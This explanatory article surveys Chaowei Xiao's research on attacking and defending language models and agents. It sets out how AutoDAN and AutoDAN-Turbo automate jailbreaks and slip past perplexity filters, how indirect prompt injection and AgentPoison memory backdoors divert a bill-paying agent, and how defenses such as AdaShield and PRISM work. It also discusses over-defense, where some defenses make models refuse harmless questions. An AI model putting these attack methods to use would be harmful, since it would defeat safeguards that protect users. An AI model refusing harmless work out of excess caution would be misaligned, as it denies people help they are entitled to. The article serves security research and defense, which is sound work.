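# Chaowei Xiao's research on the security of language models and AI agents

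## Chaowei Xiao's group and the attacks it studies

Chaowei Xiao is a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who studies how machine-learning systems fail under deliberate attack. He leads the Safe And secure Foundation mOdel systems Lab (SaFoLab), which now works mainly on large language models and agents. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a mail client or a payment service, reading the results, and deciding on the next step. With collaborators at several universities, the group designs attacks on these systems, builds defenses, and tests both its own defenses and those built by others.

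### Career and affiliations

Xiao received a bachelor's degree from Tsinghua University in 2015 and a doctorate from the University of Michigan in 2020, according to *Chaowei Xiao*, an old NVIDIA biography written when he was both a research scientist there and an assistant professor at Arizona State University. He then moved to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, almost certainly in 2023. CDIS, the computing school there, welcomed him in the same notice as a statistician who had finished a PhD that summer. The date also fits the path of one of his doctoral students, Wang, who graduated from college in June 2022, spent a first year at Arizona State and continued in Madison.

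Xiao writes that he spent two years at Wisconsin before joining Johns Hopkins. His lab, SaFoLab, was still reporting a Wisconsin award in December 2024, and its biography page, *Chaowei Xiao*, last updated in January 2026, lists him at Johns Hopkins. These dates put the move in 2025.

Several descriptions of Xiao's affiliations are out of date. AI2050's *Fellows Community*, the directory of a Schmidt Sciences fellowship he won in 2024, and his lab's old website both list him at Wisconsin. Arizona State University's *Chaowei Xiao*, a notice of his appointment there, describes NVIDIA as a former employer, but he is now a faculty researcher at the company alongside his professorship.

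### From road signs to language models

Xiao's early research dealt with adversarial examples: inputs that an attacker has altered so that a model gets them wrong, although a person would see nothing much amiss. The best-known case is a stop sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, presented at a leading computer vision conference in 2018, asked whether a few stickers could make an image classifier misread a real sign from a moving car. Earlier attacks had mostly changed digital images, pixel by pixel, and a camera at a distance may not even register changes that small. The team therefore looked for a visible pattern of color changes, $\delta$, that solves

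$$\underset{\delta}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\; \lambda\lVert M_x\cdot\delta\rVert_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

The last term pushes the classifier $f_\theta$ toward the label the attacker wants, $y^*$. $J$ measures how far the classifier is from giving that label, averaged over many pictures $x_i$ of the sign at different distances, angles and light levels. $T_i$ turns and scales the pattern to match each picture. The mask $M_x$ confines the pattern to patches on the sign that look like ordinary graffiti. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the change small, and NPS penalizes colors that a printer cannot reproduce.

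Black and white stickers computed this way made the classifier mistake the stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving vehicle. The same classifier was 91% accurate on ordinary test images. The researchers showed that an attack found by numerical optimization can survive printing, distance and changing light. They did not show that a production car would have run the sign, because they had built the classifier themselves and had complete access to it. They also gave it images already cropped to the sign, so the experiment did not test the separate task of finding a sign in a street scene.

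A bibliographic database lists at least 179 papers from 2014 to 2025 under the entry *Chaowei Xiao*. Judging by their titles, the papers mostly concern cameras, laser sensors and self-driving cars until 2022. Attacks on large language models appear in 2023 and attacks on agents in 2024. Much of the method carried over, since an attacker can also search for text that pushes a model toward a chosen output. Text is harder to search because an attacker has to replace whole words and can't make gradual changes, such as darkening a pixel by one percent.

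Xiao's stated aim is safe AI "with both practical robustness and provable guarantee", pursued through both the model and the system around it. Practical robustness means that a defense holds up against attacks in experiments. A provable guarantee is a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed, for instance that no change to an image below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer. Work on the model involves training it to resist attack, while work on the system restricts what the surrounding software lets the model do, so that even a successful attack cannot cause much damage. The main papers on language models and agents rely on experiments and mostly address practical robustness.

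### Who led which work

Xiao did nearly all of this research with others. He was the sixth of nine authors on the road-sign paper, and Kevin Eykholt and Ivan Evtimov were the joint lead authors. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) automated the writing of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Its first author is Xiaogeng Liu, then a student at Wisconsin, and Xiao is listed last, the position that usually marks the senior researcher. Liu has since transferred to Johns Hopkins, according to SaFoLab's *People* page. Jiongxiao Wang, the student who followed Xiao from Arizona to Madison, led *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), which studies tampering with the worked examples in a prompt.

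*AgentPoison* (2024), an attack on the stored memory of agents, came from the group of Bo Li, a co-author of the earlier road-sign paper. The recent benchmarks (standard test sets) for agent security came from Washington University in St. Louis. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests defenses on tasks that an agent cannot plan in advance. Ning Zhang and Xiao jointly advise its first author, Hao Li, a doctoral student at the university. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a test in which the attack adjusts to the defense. Xiao is the third of its six authors.

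The overlap between these teams raises a fair concern about researchers evaluating their own work. *AgentDyn* offers some reassurance, since it reports serious shortcomings in PIGuard and DRIFT, two defenses that Hao Li and Xiao helped create.

### One assistant and five ways in

Suppose a household uses an AI agent that reads email and pays bills, and a user asks it to pay this month's electricity bill. The agent searches the inbox, opens the power company's message, finds the amount and account number, and calls the payment tool. Attackers can interfere at five points, and both the attacker and the victim change from one point to the next.

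The first is the user's own prompt. Here the attacker is the user, who might ask for an email that would trick a neighbor into giving up bank details. If the model refuses, the user may try a jailbreak. If that works, it harms the neighbor and the developer whose rules have failed.

Many developers also put worked examples, called demonstrations, in the prompt for the model to imitate. The assistant's prompt might contain three old emails, each labeled "bill" or "not a bill". Someone who can alter those examples, perhaps by tampering with a template that many developers copy, can make the model mislabel a new email without changing the email itself. If that email is a bill, the user may not pay it.

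Attacks can also reach an agent more slowly, through its memory. An agent with memory saves notes when a session ends and looks some of them up when the next one begins. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes this with two equations. After session $t$ the memory becomes $M_t=U(M_{t-1},\tau_t)$, where $\tau_t$ is the full record of the session and $U$ is whatever update the memory software makes. Before session $t$ the agent retrieves $c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},x_t)$, the stored material that the retrieval method $\rho$ selects for the new request $x_t$. Suppose a stranger emails in March that the power company has a new account number. The agent reads the email while doing something else, and the claim enters $\tau_t$ and then the memory. In June the user asks the agent to pay the electricity bill, and the agent retrieves the false number. A filter that scans June's emails will miss the attack because the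 email arrived in March.

In *AgentPoison*, the attacker can add entries directly to the assistant's memory or knowledge base. The attack is a backdoor, a planted behavior that stays hidden until a particular string, called the trigger, appears in the input. An owner who tests the assistant on everyday requests would see it behave normally.

Attackers can also use tool results, which are what the agent gets back when it opens an email, a file or a web page. Planting instructions in this content to divert the agent from the user's task is called prompt injection, and researchers call it indirect when the user isn't the attacker. Anyone who can email the user could attempt it. Ma and colleagues assume that the user, the model and the software that runs the tools can be trusted, and that only the content the tools return may be malicious. They distinguish two goals an attacker may have. One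 is to make the agent call a tool that the user never asked for, such as one that forwards the inbox to a stranger. The other is to make it call the right tool with the wrong details, so that it pays the electricity bill into the attacker's account.

Finally, if the assistant accepts a photographed bill, someone can manipulate the image, much as Eykholt and colleagues manipulated the sign. Researchers outside Xiao's group also study this kind of attack. Zimmerman (2026), in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, describes work at Florida International University in which tiny pixel changes caused small models to bypass their safeguards. The victim depends on who supplied the image, since a user can upload an altered one as a jailbreak and an outsider can send one to an unsuspecting user.

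### How the experiments keep score

Nearly every experiment on agents measures attack success rate and utility. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Utility is the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Li and colleagues measure utility both with and without an attack.

For example, pairing each of ten household tasks with each of two attacker goals, such as diverting a payment and forwarding an inbox, gives twenty attack cases. The figures below are invented.

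| Defense | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 10 (80%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Block every tool call | 0 of 10 (0%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Pay only accounts the user has approved | 7 of 10 (70%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |

Judging defenses by the last column alone favors one that blocks everything, because the agent then can't do anything for the attacker, but it also can't pay the user's bill. When Li and colleagues tested CaMeL, a strict defense from another team, on their unpredictable tasks, both utility and attack success were zero. A milder form of the problem is over-defense, where a defense blocks harmless content or actions that the user's task needs. For example, a filter that deletes every instruction it finds in an email will also delete the power company's request to log in before viewing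 the invoice. The two percentages in a row don't have to add up to 100, since an agent can pay the bill and forward the inbox in the same session.

Attack success rates from different papers are rarely comparable because researchers judge success in different ways. In a simulated household, software can check whether the money moved. For a jailbreak, someone has to decide whether the model's text counts as a harmful answer. A common shortcut is to search the text for stock refusal phrases and count the attack as successful if there are none, but then a model that rambles without refusing would be counted as jailbroken.

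The attacker's access to the model matters just as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only outputs. Eykholt and colleagues chose the white-box setting partly because a defender should plan for a strong opponent, and partly because they thought an attacker could reconstruct a close copy of a car's model. Black-box attackers have to work by trial and error instead of using gradients, which takes more queries and computing, but they are the more realistic threat to a commercial product whose weights are secret. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey drawing on 78 papers, finds that research on these attacks has gradually moved from white-box experiments on bare models to black-box experiments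 on agents.

Attacks can also be fixed or adaptive. A fixed attack uses the same text against every defense, while an adaptive attacker adjusts the text to the defense in place. If the household's mail filter looks for one suspicious phrase, a fixed attack containing that phrase fails every time, so the filter appears perfect even though a reworded email could get past it. An attacker can adapt without inside knowledge. The one that Ma and colleagues simulate never learns which defense is running and sees only whether each attempt worked. As a warning, they cite research on image classifiers, where many defenses reported strong results against fixed attacks and then failed against adaptive ones. A 2020 study broke thirteen defenses whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks of their own.

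One simple filter relies on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text looks to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens, the words or word fragments that a model processes, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Ordinary prose scores low. Gibberish can score in the thousands, so a filter can reject any prompt above a threshold. This was a real obstacle for automated jailbreaks in 2023, when the leading method, GCG, used gradients to assemble strings of nonsense. According to Liu and colleagues, a perplexity check could wipe out its success completely. They built AutoDAN to write jailbreaks that read like normal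 sentences.

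## Automated jailbreaks, and defenses for models that read images

In 2023, people could jailbreak a chatbot by writing a prompt by hand or running GCG. The best-known handwritten prompts, the DAN ("Do Anything Now") family, asked the model to play an assistant with no rules. They read like ordinary English, but they took time to write and might stop working when the developer updated the model. GCG automated the work but produced gibberish. Liu and colleagues released AutoDAN, which automatically improves a handwritten prompt, in October 2023 and presented it in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Also in October 2023, Zhu and colleagues gave the same name to a different method that, unlike Liu's, uses gradients.

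### How AutoDAN searches

AutoDAN is a genetic algorithm, a kind of search that keeps a population of candidates and recombines the strongest ones. A language model first rewrites one DAN prompt many times to create a varied starting population, and then every version gets a fitness score. A harmful question has no single correct answer to aim for, so the score measures how likely the target model is to start its reply by agreeing to help. For a jailbreak $J$ attached to a question $Q$, it is

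$$S_J=\ln P(r_1,\dots,r_k\mid J,Q)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln P(r_j\mid J,Q,r_1,\dots,r_{j-1})$$

where $r_1,\dots,r_k$ are the tokens of a fixed, compliant opening. A score of −1 means that the model would open this way with a probability of $e^{-1}$, or about 37%. A score of −2 corresponds to 14% and −3 to 5%. The search uses no gradients, but it does need the model's token probabilities, so Liu and colleagues ran it on models whose weights they had.

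In each round the best few prompts go through unchanged. The algorithm picks parents from the rest with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities:

$$P_i=\frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Suppose three prompts have scores of −1, −2 and −3. Their weights are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, which add up to 0.553, so their chances of selection are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Since the scores are logarithms, a prompt's chance is proportional to the probability of the compliant opening. Picking the lowest-scoring prompt about one time in eleven keeps some variety in the population and makes the search less likely to settle early on a mediocre prompt.

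Pairs of parents then swap sentences, and a language model occasionally rewrites one of the offspring. Swapping whole sentences can't improve the wording inside them, so AutoDAN also scores individual words. A word's score is the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, averaged with the word's score from the previous round. A word that scored −2 last time and −1 this time ends up at −1.5. This averaging, called momentum, keeps a single round from counting too much. High-scoring words replace their near-synonyms in other prompts. The search stops when the target's reply contains no stock refusal phrase or the search reaches its limit on rounds.

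Most of the attack's improvement over a plain genetic algorithm comes from the human prompt and the language model's rewriting. On Llama2-7b-chat, a small open model from Meta, the plain algorithm succeeded on 27% of requests. Starting from a DAN prompt raised this to 42%, and having a language model rewrite the prompts raised it to 56%. The word-level search added the last five points.

### AutoDAN against GCG

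Liu and colleagues compared the attacks on AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests released with GCG. They judged success by searching the replies for stock refusal phrases. They also tested the attacks against a perplexity filter, whose threshold they set using the AdvBench requests.

| Attack success rate | Vicuna-7b | Guanaco-7b | Llama2-7b-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten DAN | 34.2% | 36.2% | 2.3% |
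| GCG | 97.1% | 98.1% | 45.4% |
| GCG with perplexity filter | 39.2% | 40.6% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 97.7% | 98.5% | 60.8% |
| AutoDAN with perplexity filter | 97.7% | 98.5% | 60.8% |

Without the filter, AutoDAN was clearly ahead only on Llama2, because both attacks nearly always worked on the other two models. The filter widened AutoDAN's lead. It stopped none of AutoDAN's readable prompts for Llama2, which had an average perplexity of about 54, compared with 1,028 for GCG's gibberish. It stopped GCG completely on Llama2, but GCG still succeeded around 40% of the time on Vicuna and Guanaco, presumably because some of its strings stayed below the filter's perplexity threshold.

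AutoDAN's prompts also transferred better to models not used in the search. Prompts made on Llama2 worked on Vicuna 73% of the time, but prompts made on Vicuna worked on Llama2 only 6.4% of the time. On OpenAI's commercial models, the Llama2 prompts worked 66% of the time against an early version of GPT-3.5 but less than 1% of the time against GPT-4.

Scoring by refusal phrases is less reliable than the table suggests. Five people judged 50 of Llama2's replies to GCG prompts, and by majority vote seven replies really answered the harmful question. The keyword check also counted seven successes, but only one reply was on both lists, so the two methods agreed on only 76% of the replies. The keyword check counted rambling replies as successes, and it counted some harmful answers as refusals because they ended with a warning. GPT-4 was a better judge, agreeing with the people 90% of the time.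 By its count, AutoDAN's success rate on Llama2 was 66%.

A more serious limit is the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The team tested Llama2 without one and acknowledged that the search does poorly against a strong one. This may explain AutoDAN's low success rate on HarmBench, another team's benchmark of 400 harmful requests, with responses judged by a specially trained classifier. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists the original AutoDAN's success rate there as 0.5% on Llama2-7b-chat, against 32.5% for GCG. On Vicuna-7b, both attacks succeeded about 66% of the time. The requests and the judge also differed from those in the original tests, so the system prompt may not account for the whole gap, but AutoDAN's lead over GCG on Llama2 clearly depended on the test conditions.

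### From single prompts to a library of strategies

AutoDAN-Turbo (ICLR 2025) drops the fitness score and needs only the target's replies, so it also works on commercial models. One language model writes a jailbreak, the target replies, and a second model scores how harmful the reply is. When one attempt scores higher than another, a third model compares the two prompts and describes what changed, and the system saves that description in a library as a "strategy".

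The library stores each strategy with the reply it improved on. If the target later gives a similar refusal, the system finds the strategies that got past such refusals before and gives the most successful ones to the attacking model, which can also combine them. People can add strategies, but the system doesn't need them to.

On HarmBench, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 88.5% of requests against a late-2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. Across eight models it averaged 57.7%, compared with 33.1% for the runner-up, Rainbow Teaming, which uses eight human-devised strategies. Liu and colleagues built the attack's library of strategies on the same requests they used for the test, which could have inflated the result, but success fell by less than 4% when they tried the strategies on requests from other collections. The attack could make up to 150 attempts per request, and a provider might notice so many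 variations of one harmful question.

The results varied widely between developers. Jailbreaks succeeded on only 1.6% of requests to Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023, and on about 35% of requests to Llama2-7b-chat, a far less capable model than GPT-4 Turbo. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak in these tests.

In *AutoDAN-Reasoning*, Liu and Xiao (2025) kept the finished library and tried two methods that use more computation on each attack. With best-of-N, the attacking model writes several prompts from the same strategies, sends them all to the target and keeps the one that scores highest. Beam search looks for good combinations of strategies. It tries strategies one at a time, keeps the best few, adds another strategy to each, and again keeps only the best.

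Beam search raised the HarmBench success rate from 68.9% to 84.5% on Llama-3.1-70B, a larger open model, and from 21.2% to 33.7% on OpenAI's o4-mini. Choosing the best of eight prompts reached only 26.1% on o4-mini. Liu and Xiao conclude that combining strategies matters most for well-defended models. They may be right, but part of the gain could come from trying more prompts. As they describe the algorithm, a beam of eight tries at least 72 prompts per turn once it starts combining strategies, while best-of-eight tries only eight. The o4-mini version they attacked dates from April 2025, so the 33.7% is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

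### Text jailbreaks on models that read images

A multimodal model that accepts images is usually a language model with an image-processing component attached. Most early research on jailbreaking these models focused on the image. In *JailBreakV*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked whether the older text attacks still worked on them.

JailBreakV-28K is a set of 28,000 jailbreak test cases for models that read images. It started from 2,000 harmful requests in 16 categories, which were turned into 89,940 text jailbreaks using several known methods. The 5,000 that worked on the most language models were each paired with four images: a blank, random noise, an ordinary photograph, and a generated picture related to the request. These pairs make up 20,000 of the test cases. The other 8,000 are image attacks, in which the harmful content is in the picture itself, either as written words or as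 a scene.

Ten open multimodal models gave harmful answers to 50.5% of the text jailbreaks on average, as judged by Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The image shown with the text made little difference. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for instance, failed on 59.9% of the text attacks with a blank image and 63.2% with a related one. None of the image attacks succeeded more than 30% of the time on any model. *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, an independent 2024 test, likewise found that visual jailbreaks transferred less well between models than textual ones.

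The comparison favors text attacks because Luo and colleagues selected roughly the strongest 5% of their text jailbreaks but used the image attacks without any such selection. Llama Guard both selected the text jailbreaks and judged the final results, so any prompts that tended to fool it would have had an advantage at both stages. The finding that text attacks also work on models that read images doesn't depend on this comparison. Adding image input to a language model doesn't stop the text attacks that work on it, so a developer has to defend against text and image attacks together.

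### AdaShield and the choice of a protective prompt

*AdaShield* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision, addresses attacks that put the harmful request in an image. In one such attack, FigStep, the user uploads an image of the request written as a title above an empty numbered list and asks the model to fill in the list. The typed text is harmless, so safety training based mostly on typed requests may not apply.

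AdaShield leaves the model's weights alone and adds an instruction in front of the user's question. In the simple version the instruction is fixed and written by hand. It asks the model to examine the image and the text step by step, to refuse if it finds something harmful, and otherwise to answer normally. The adaptive version prepares a whole pool of instructions and chooses among them:

1. The target model answers a small set of malicious image questions with the current protective prompt in place.
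2. If it gives a harmful answer, a second language model, the defender, sees the answer and the prompt that failed. It rewrites the prompt and adds rules for that kind of request.
3. The refined prompts go into the pool, where each suits a different type of attack.
4. When a real user sends a question, the system compares it with the pool and adds the prompt that fits best.
5. If nothing in the pool is similar enough, the system can treat the question as harmless and add no prompt, as *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which used AdaShield as one of its test defenses, describes.

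The last step is meant to limit over-defense. A warning before every question could lead the model to treat a photographed electricity bill as a threat. With a threshold, the bill should match nothing in the pool and reach the model without a warning, but a new kind of attack might also match nothing and arrive without one.

*MMJ-Bench* (2024), an outside comparison, supports the basic claim. On a standard set of image attacks, the average success rate across six models fell from about 22% to 3.5% with the fixed prompt and to 2% with the adaptive version, so most of the benefit came from the handwritten warning. Wang and colleagues report no loss of general ability on standard harmless tasks, but those tasks are a fairly weak test of over-defense. A cautious prompt is most likely to cause trouble with harmless questions that look dangerous, such as one about the maximum dose of a medicine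 shown in a photo.

"Adaptive" in AdaShield's name refers to the choice of prompt and doesn't mean that the defense has withstood adaptive attacks. The attacks in *MMJ-Bench* were fixed. *Jailbreak Large Vision-Language Models Through Multi-Modal Linkage* (2024) argues that earlier image attacks struggled against GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, partly because they left the harmful content too exposed. The paper proposes an attack that hides this content better by scrambling the request and splitting the pieces between the image and the text.

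### PRISM and reasoning across text and image

Some requests are harmful only when the text and images are considered together. In one test case, a user provides pictures of colorful graffiti and a heritage building, then asks how to create the art in the first picture on the structure in the second. Neither picture is objectionable, and the question alone is harmless. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, trained models to catch such cases by reasoning in four stages. The model considers what the text is asking for, describes the image with that question in mind, considers what the two mean together, and then either answers or refuses with a reason. The first author is Nanxi Li, not the Hao Li who led *AgentDyn*.

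Training begins with about 6,000 worked examples, half of them harmful requests and half harmless ones. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning for the harmful half, guided by labels from human annotators. After this the model learns from 10,000 pairs of its own reasoning steps, in which one step is better than the other. To find these pairs, the team used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores many branching continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. At each stage the model writes three candidates, and the search chooses which to explore by the value of

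$$\mathrm{UCB}=\frac{Q}{N}+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}}$$

$Q$ is the total reward a candidate has earned, $N$ is the number of times the search has visited it, $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the number of visits to the step before it, and $C$ is 1.5. Suppose the search has visited the earlier step ten times, and one candidate has an average reward of 0.7 over eight visits while another has 0.5 over two. Their values are about 1.5 and 2.1, so the search picks the second candidate, which has a lower average but has barely been tried.

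The design is unusual in how it assigns rewards. If a step leads to a helpful answer, the steps before it share the credit, as is normal in tree search, but safety rewards apply only to the stage that earned them. A model might describe an image well and then make a bad decision about it, and punishing the description would teach the model the wrong lesson. When Li and colleagues passed safety rewards back to earlier stages as well, the attack success rate on MIS, a benchmark of harmful questions about several images, rose from 6% to 11%, and the model's score for helpfulness on ordinary tasks fell from 48.9 to 43.1.

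PRISM's main competitors were three earlier training methods, SafeRLHF-V, SPA-VL and VLGuard. The table gives results on Qwen2-VL, an open model from Alibaba. The first three columns are attack success rates, each judged by its benchmark's own method, and the last is a helpfulness score out of 100.

| Defense | JailBreakV-28K, text attacks | JailBreakV-28K, image attacks | MIS, hard cases | Helpfulness |
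|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 20.2% | 78.0% | 54.4 |
| SafeRLHF-V | 3.1% | 4.3% | 70.3% | 12.9 |
| SPA-VL | 2.0% | 5.1% | 30.1% | 46.8 |
| VLGuard | 1.7% | 0.0% | 7.3% | 17.7 |
| PRISM | 1.5% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 48.9 |

VLGuard was slightly safer than PRISM on the hard cases, but it made the model refuse so many harmless questions that the model lost two thirds of its helpfulness. With PRISM, the model lost about a tenth. The better defenses have similar results in the first two columns because all of them stop nearly everything in JailBreakV-28K. They differ more on the hard cases, where the training examples that are harmful only in combination mattered most. When the team left those examples out of the first training phase, the attack success rate on the hard cases was 55%.

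Qwen3-VL, a later model in the same family, failed on 12.8% of the hard cases with no added defense, compared with 64% for Qwen2.5-VL, the generation in between. PRISM reduced Qwen3-VL's failure rate to 2.7% but also lowered its helpfulness score from 66.0 to 62.5. Whatever Alibaba changed between the two versions removed most of the problem PRISM was designed to solve, at least on this benchmark.

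PRISM can also use extra computation when answering, much as AutoDAN-Reasoning does for attacks. The model writes several versions of each reasoning step, scores them itself and continues from the best. With eight times the computation, it safely handled 90% of a particularly difficult set of MIS questions.

The team tested PRISM against an adaptive attack in one experiment. They used IDEATOR, in which another multimodal model writes text and image prompts, studies its failed attempts and changes its approach. Each time the attacker revised its strategy, its success rate against the undefended model jumped, while its success rate against PRISM stayed low and it needed many more queries. This is better evidence than a fixed benchmark provides, but IDEATOR dates from 2024 and its inventors could not have designed it with PRISM in mind. An attacker who knew about PRISM's four stages might, for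 example, try to corrupt the image description so that the later reasoning starts from a false one.

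## Poisoned examples and poisoned agent memory

A jailbreak works through the user's request, but an attacker can also leave the request unchanged and alter the demonstrations, the worked examples that come before it in the prompt. Language models learn tasks from these examples without retraining (in-context learning), so altered examples can produce wrong answers. Many agents fetch their demonstrations from memory, and an attacker who can plant entries there doesn't need access to the prompt.

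### Changing the examples but not the question

*Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* introduced an attack called advICL. It starts from a prompt containing $N$ demonstrations, each a text $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, followed by a test text $x$ whose correct label is $y$. It then looks for small edits $\delta_i$ to the demonstrations that solve

$$\min_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N} P\big(y\mid (x_1+\delta_1,y_1),\dots,(x_N+\delta_N,y_N),\,x\big)$$

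The attack edits the demonstrations to make the correct answer less likely, but leaves the labels and the test text unchanged. Each edited demonstration must score at least 0.8 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the original. The search finds the words that most affect the answer and tries small changes to each, such as swapping two letters or replacing the word. It needs the probabilities the model gives to the possible labels, but not gradients.

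In one case, LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, classified an article about a footballer as "athlete" with 89% confidence. After a few edits to the demonstrations, such as misspelling "River" as "Rievr" in an article about a Romanian river, it classified the same article as "artist".

The team tested three small models on four classification tasks. The attack success rate is the share of correct answers that the attack turned into wrong ones. These are the results for LLaMA-7B:

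| Task | 1 example | 4 examples | 8 examples | 8 examples, unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of an article | 59.4% | 91.3% | 97.7% | 72.3% |
| Sentiment of a film review | 41.9% | 44.0% | 56.4% | 41.0% |
| Type of question | 42.0% | 78.4% | 90.8% | 50.1% |
| Whether one text implies another | 77.6% | 99.7% | 100% | 9.7% |

The attack's success rate rose with the number of demonstrations on every task and model, and the team concluded that adding demonstrations makes models less robust. Part of the effect comes from the setup, because each demonstration has its own edit limit and eight give the attacker more text to change. On film reviews, LLaMA's accuracy under attack was 40% with either one or eight demonstrations. The success rate rose only because its accuracy without an attack improved from 69% to 92%, which left more correct answers for the attack to change. On article topics,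 accuracy under attack did fall, from 29% to 2%.

The basic attack tailors its edits to one known input, which an attacker will rarely have. A transferable version works through 15 sample inputs in turn and keeps an edit only if it lowers accuracy across the whole set. The last column of the table shows how much these demonstrations reduced accuracy on inputs not used in the search. The attack transferred well when the task was to classify articles by topic, but barely at all when it was to judge whether one text implies another.

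### How an agent finds its examples

An agent with thousands of stored experiences can't put them all in its prompt, so it retrieves a few that resemble the current request. It does this with an embedder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. For a request $q$ and a stored request $k$, the agents that Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) attacked with AgentPoison compute

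$$\text{similarity}(q,k)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(k)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(k)\rVert}$$

where $E$ is the embedder. The score is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. The agent takes the highest-scoring entries, each a past request with its solution, and uses them as demonstrations. A household assistant asked to pay the electricity bill would probably retrieve last month's payment.

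AgentPoison plants entries that pair an ordinary request, plus a trigger, with a harmful solution. When a later request contains the trigger, the agent should retrieve the planted entries and imitate them, while other requests should still bring up its usual entries. The attack therefore needs a trigger $t$ that solves

$$\min_t\; L_{\text{uni}}(t)+\lambda L_{\text{cpt}}(t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{tar}}(t)\le\eta_{\text{tar}},\;\;L_{\text{coh}}(t)\le\eta_{\text{coh}}$$

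where $\lambda$ is a weight and each $\eta$ is a limit. The uniqueness term, $L_{\text{uni}}$, is minus the average distance between requests with the trigger and the centers of the clusters that ordinary requests form. The compactness term, $L_{\text{cpt}}$, is the average distance between requests with the trigger and their own midpoint.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose ordinary requests form two clusters, with payment requests centered at (0, 0) and calendar requests at (6, 0). A poor trigger barely moves them, so a payment request lands at (0, 1) and a calendar request at (6, 1). Their average distance from the two centers is about 3.5, and each is 3 from their midpoint. With $\lambda=1$, the objective is −3.5 + 3 = −0.5. A good trigger moves the requests to (3, 3.5) and (3, 4.5), where their average distance from the centers is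 about 5 and each is only 0.5 from their midpoint, which lowers the objective to −4.5. The planted entries contain the same trigger, so they land in the same empty region and become the closest matches.

The target term, $L_{\text{tar}}$, is minus the probability that the language model produces the harmful action given the planted entries. The coherence term, $L_{\text{coh}}$, is the logarithm of the request's perplexity, so limiting it rules out triggers that look like gibberish. The search starts from a phrase related to the agent's task and replaces one token at a time. It uses the embedder's gradients to suggest replacements, drops those that exceed the limits, and keeps the best few candidates.

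Chen and colleagues also removed each term in turn. Without the uniqueness term, retrieval success on a question-answering agent fell from 65.5% to 25.5%, and without the compactness term it fell to 38.6%. Removing the target term reduced harmful outcomes on the question-answering agent but raised them on a health-records agent from 58.3% to 83.6%.

### What AgentPoison's success figures measure

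Chen and colleagues tested three agents, each with two language models and two embedders. They counted retrieval as successful only if every retrieved entry was planted. The target-action rate is the share of successful retrievals after which the agent produced the intended action. End-to-end impact is measured over all test cases and defined separately for each agent. For the driving agent, it means a planned path that strays too far from the correct one; for the question-answering agent, a wrong or unhelpful answer; and for the health-records agent, a command that deletes data.

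| Agent | Planted entries | Share of memory | Retrieval | Target action | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 20 of 23,000 | 0.09% | 81.2% | 80.3% | 57.5% |
| Question answering | 4 of 10,000 | 0.04% | 63.8% | 43.1% | 68.5% |
| Health records | 2 of about 700 | 0.29% | 98.4% | 54.7% | 61.6% |
| Average | | | 81.2% | 59.4% | 62.6% |

Chen and colleagues report in their abstract an average success rate above 80% on each agent. This matches the overall retrieval rate, but the rate for the question-answering agent was well below that. They also report that less than 0.1% of entries were poisoned, but the share was nearly three times that on the health-records agent. Their reported average loss of 0.74 points in normal accuracy is correct only if cases where accuracy improved are counted as zero. A plain average gives a loss of about 0.03 points, although one question-answering setup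 lost 4 points.

The impact rate is harder to interpret. If harm required successful retrieval followed by the target action, the rate would be about 81.2% × 59.4%, or 48%. The reported rate is 62.6%, so many harmful outcomes must have had another cause. Ordinary mistakes are one likely cause. The question-answering agent got between 33% and 53% of its questions wrong without any attack, and Chen and colleagues give no impact rate for unattacked agents.

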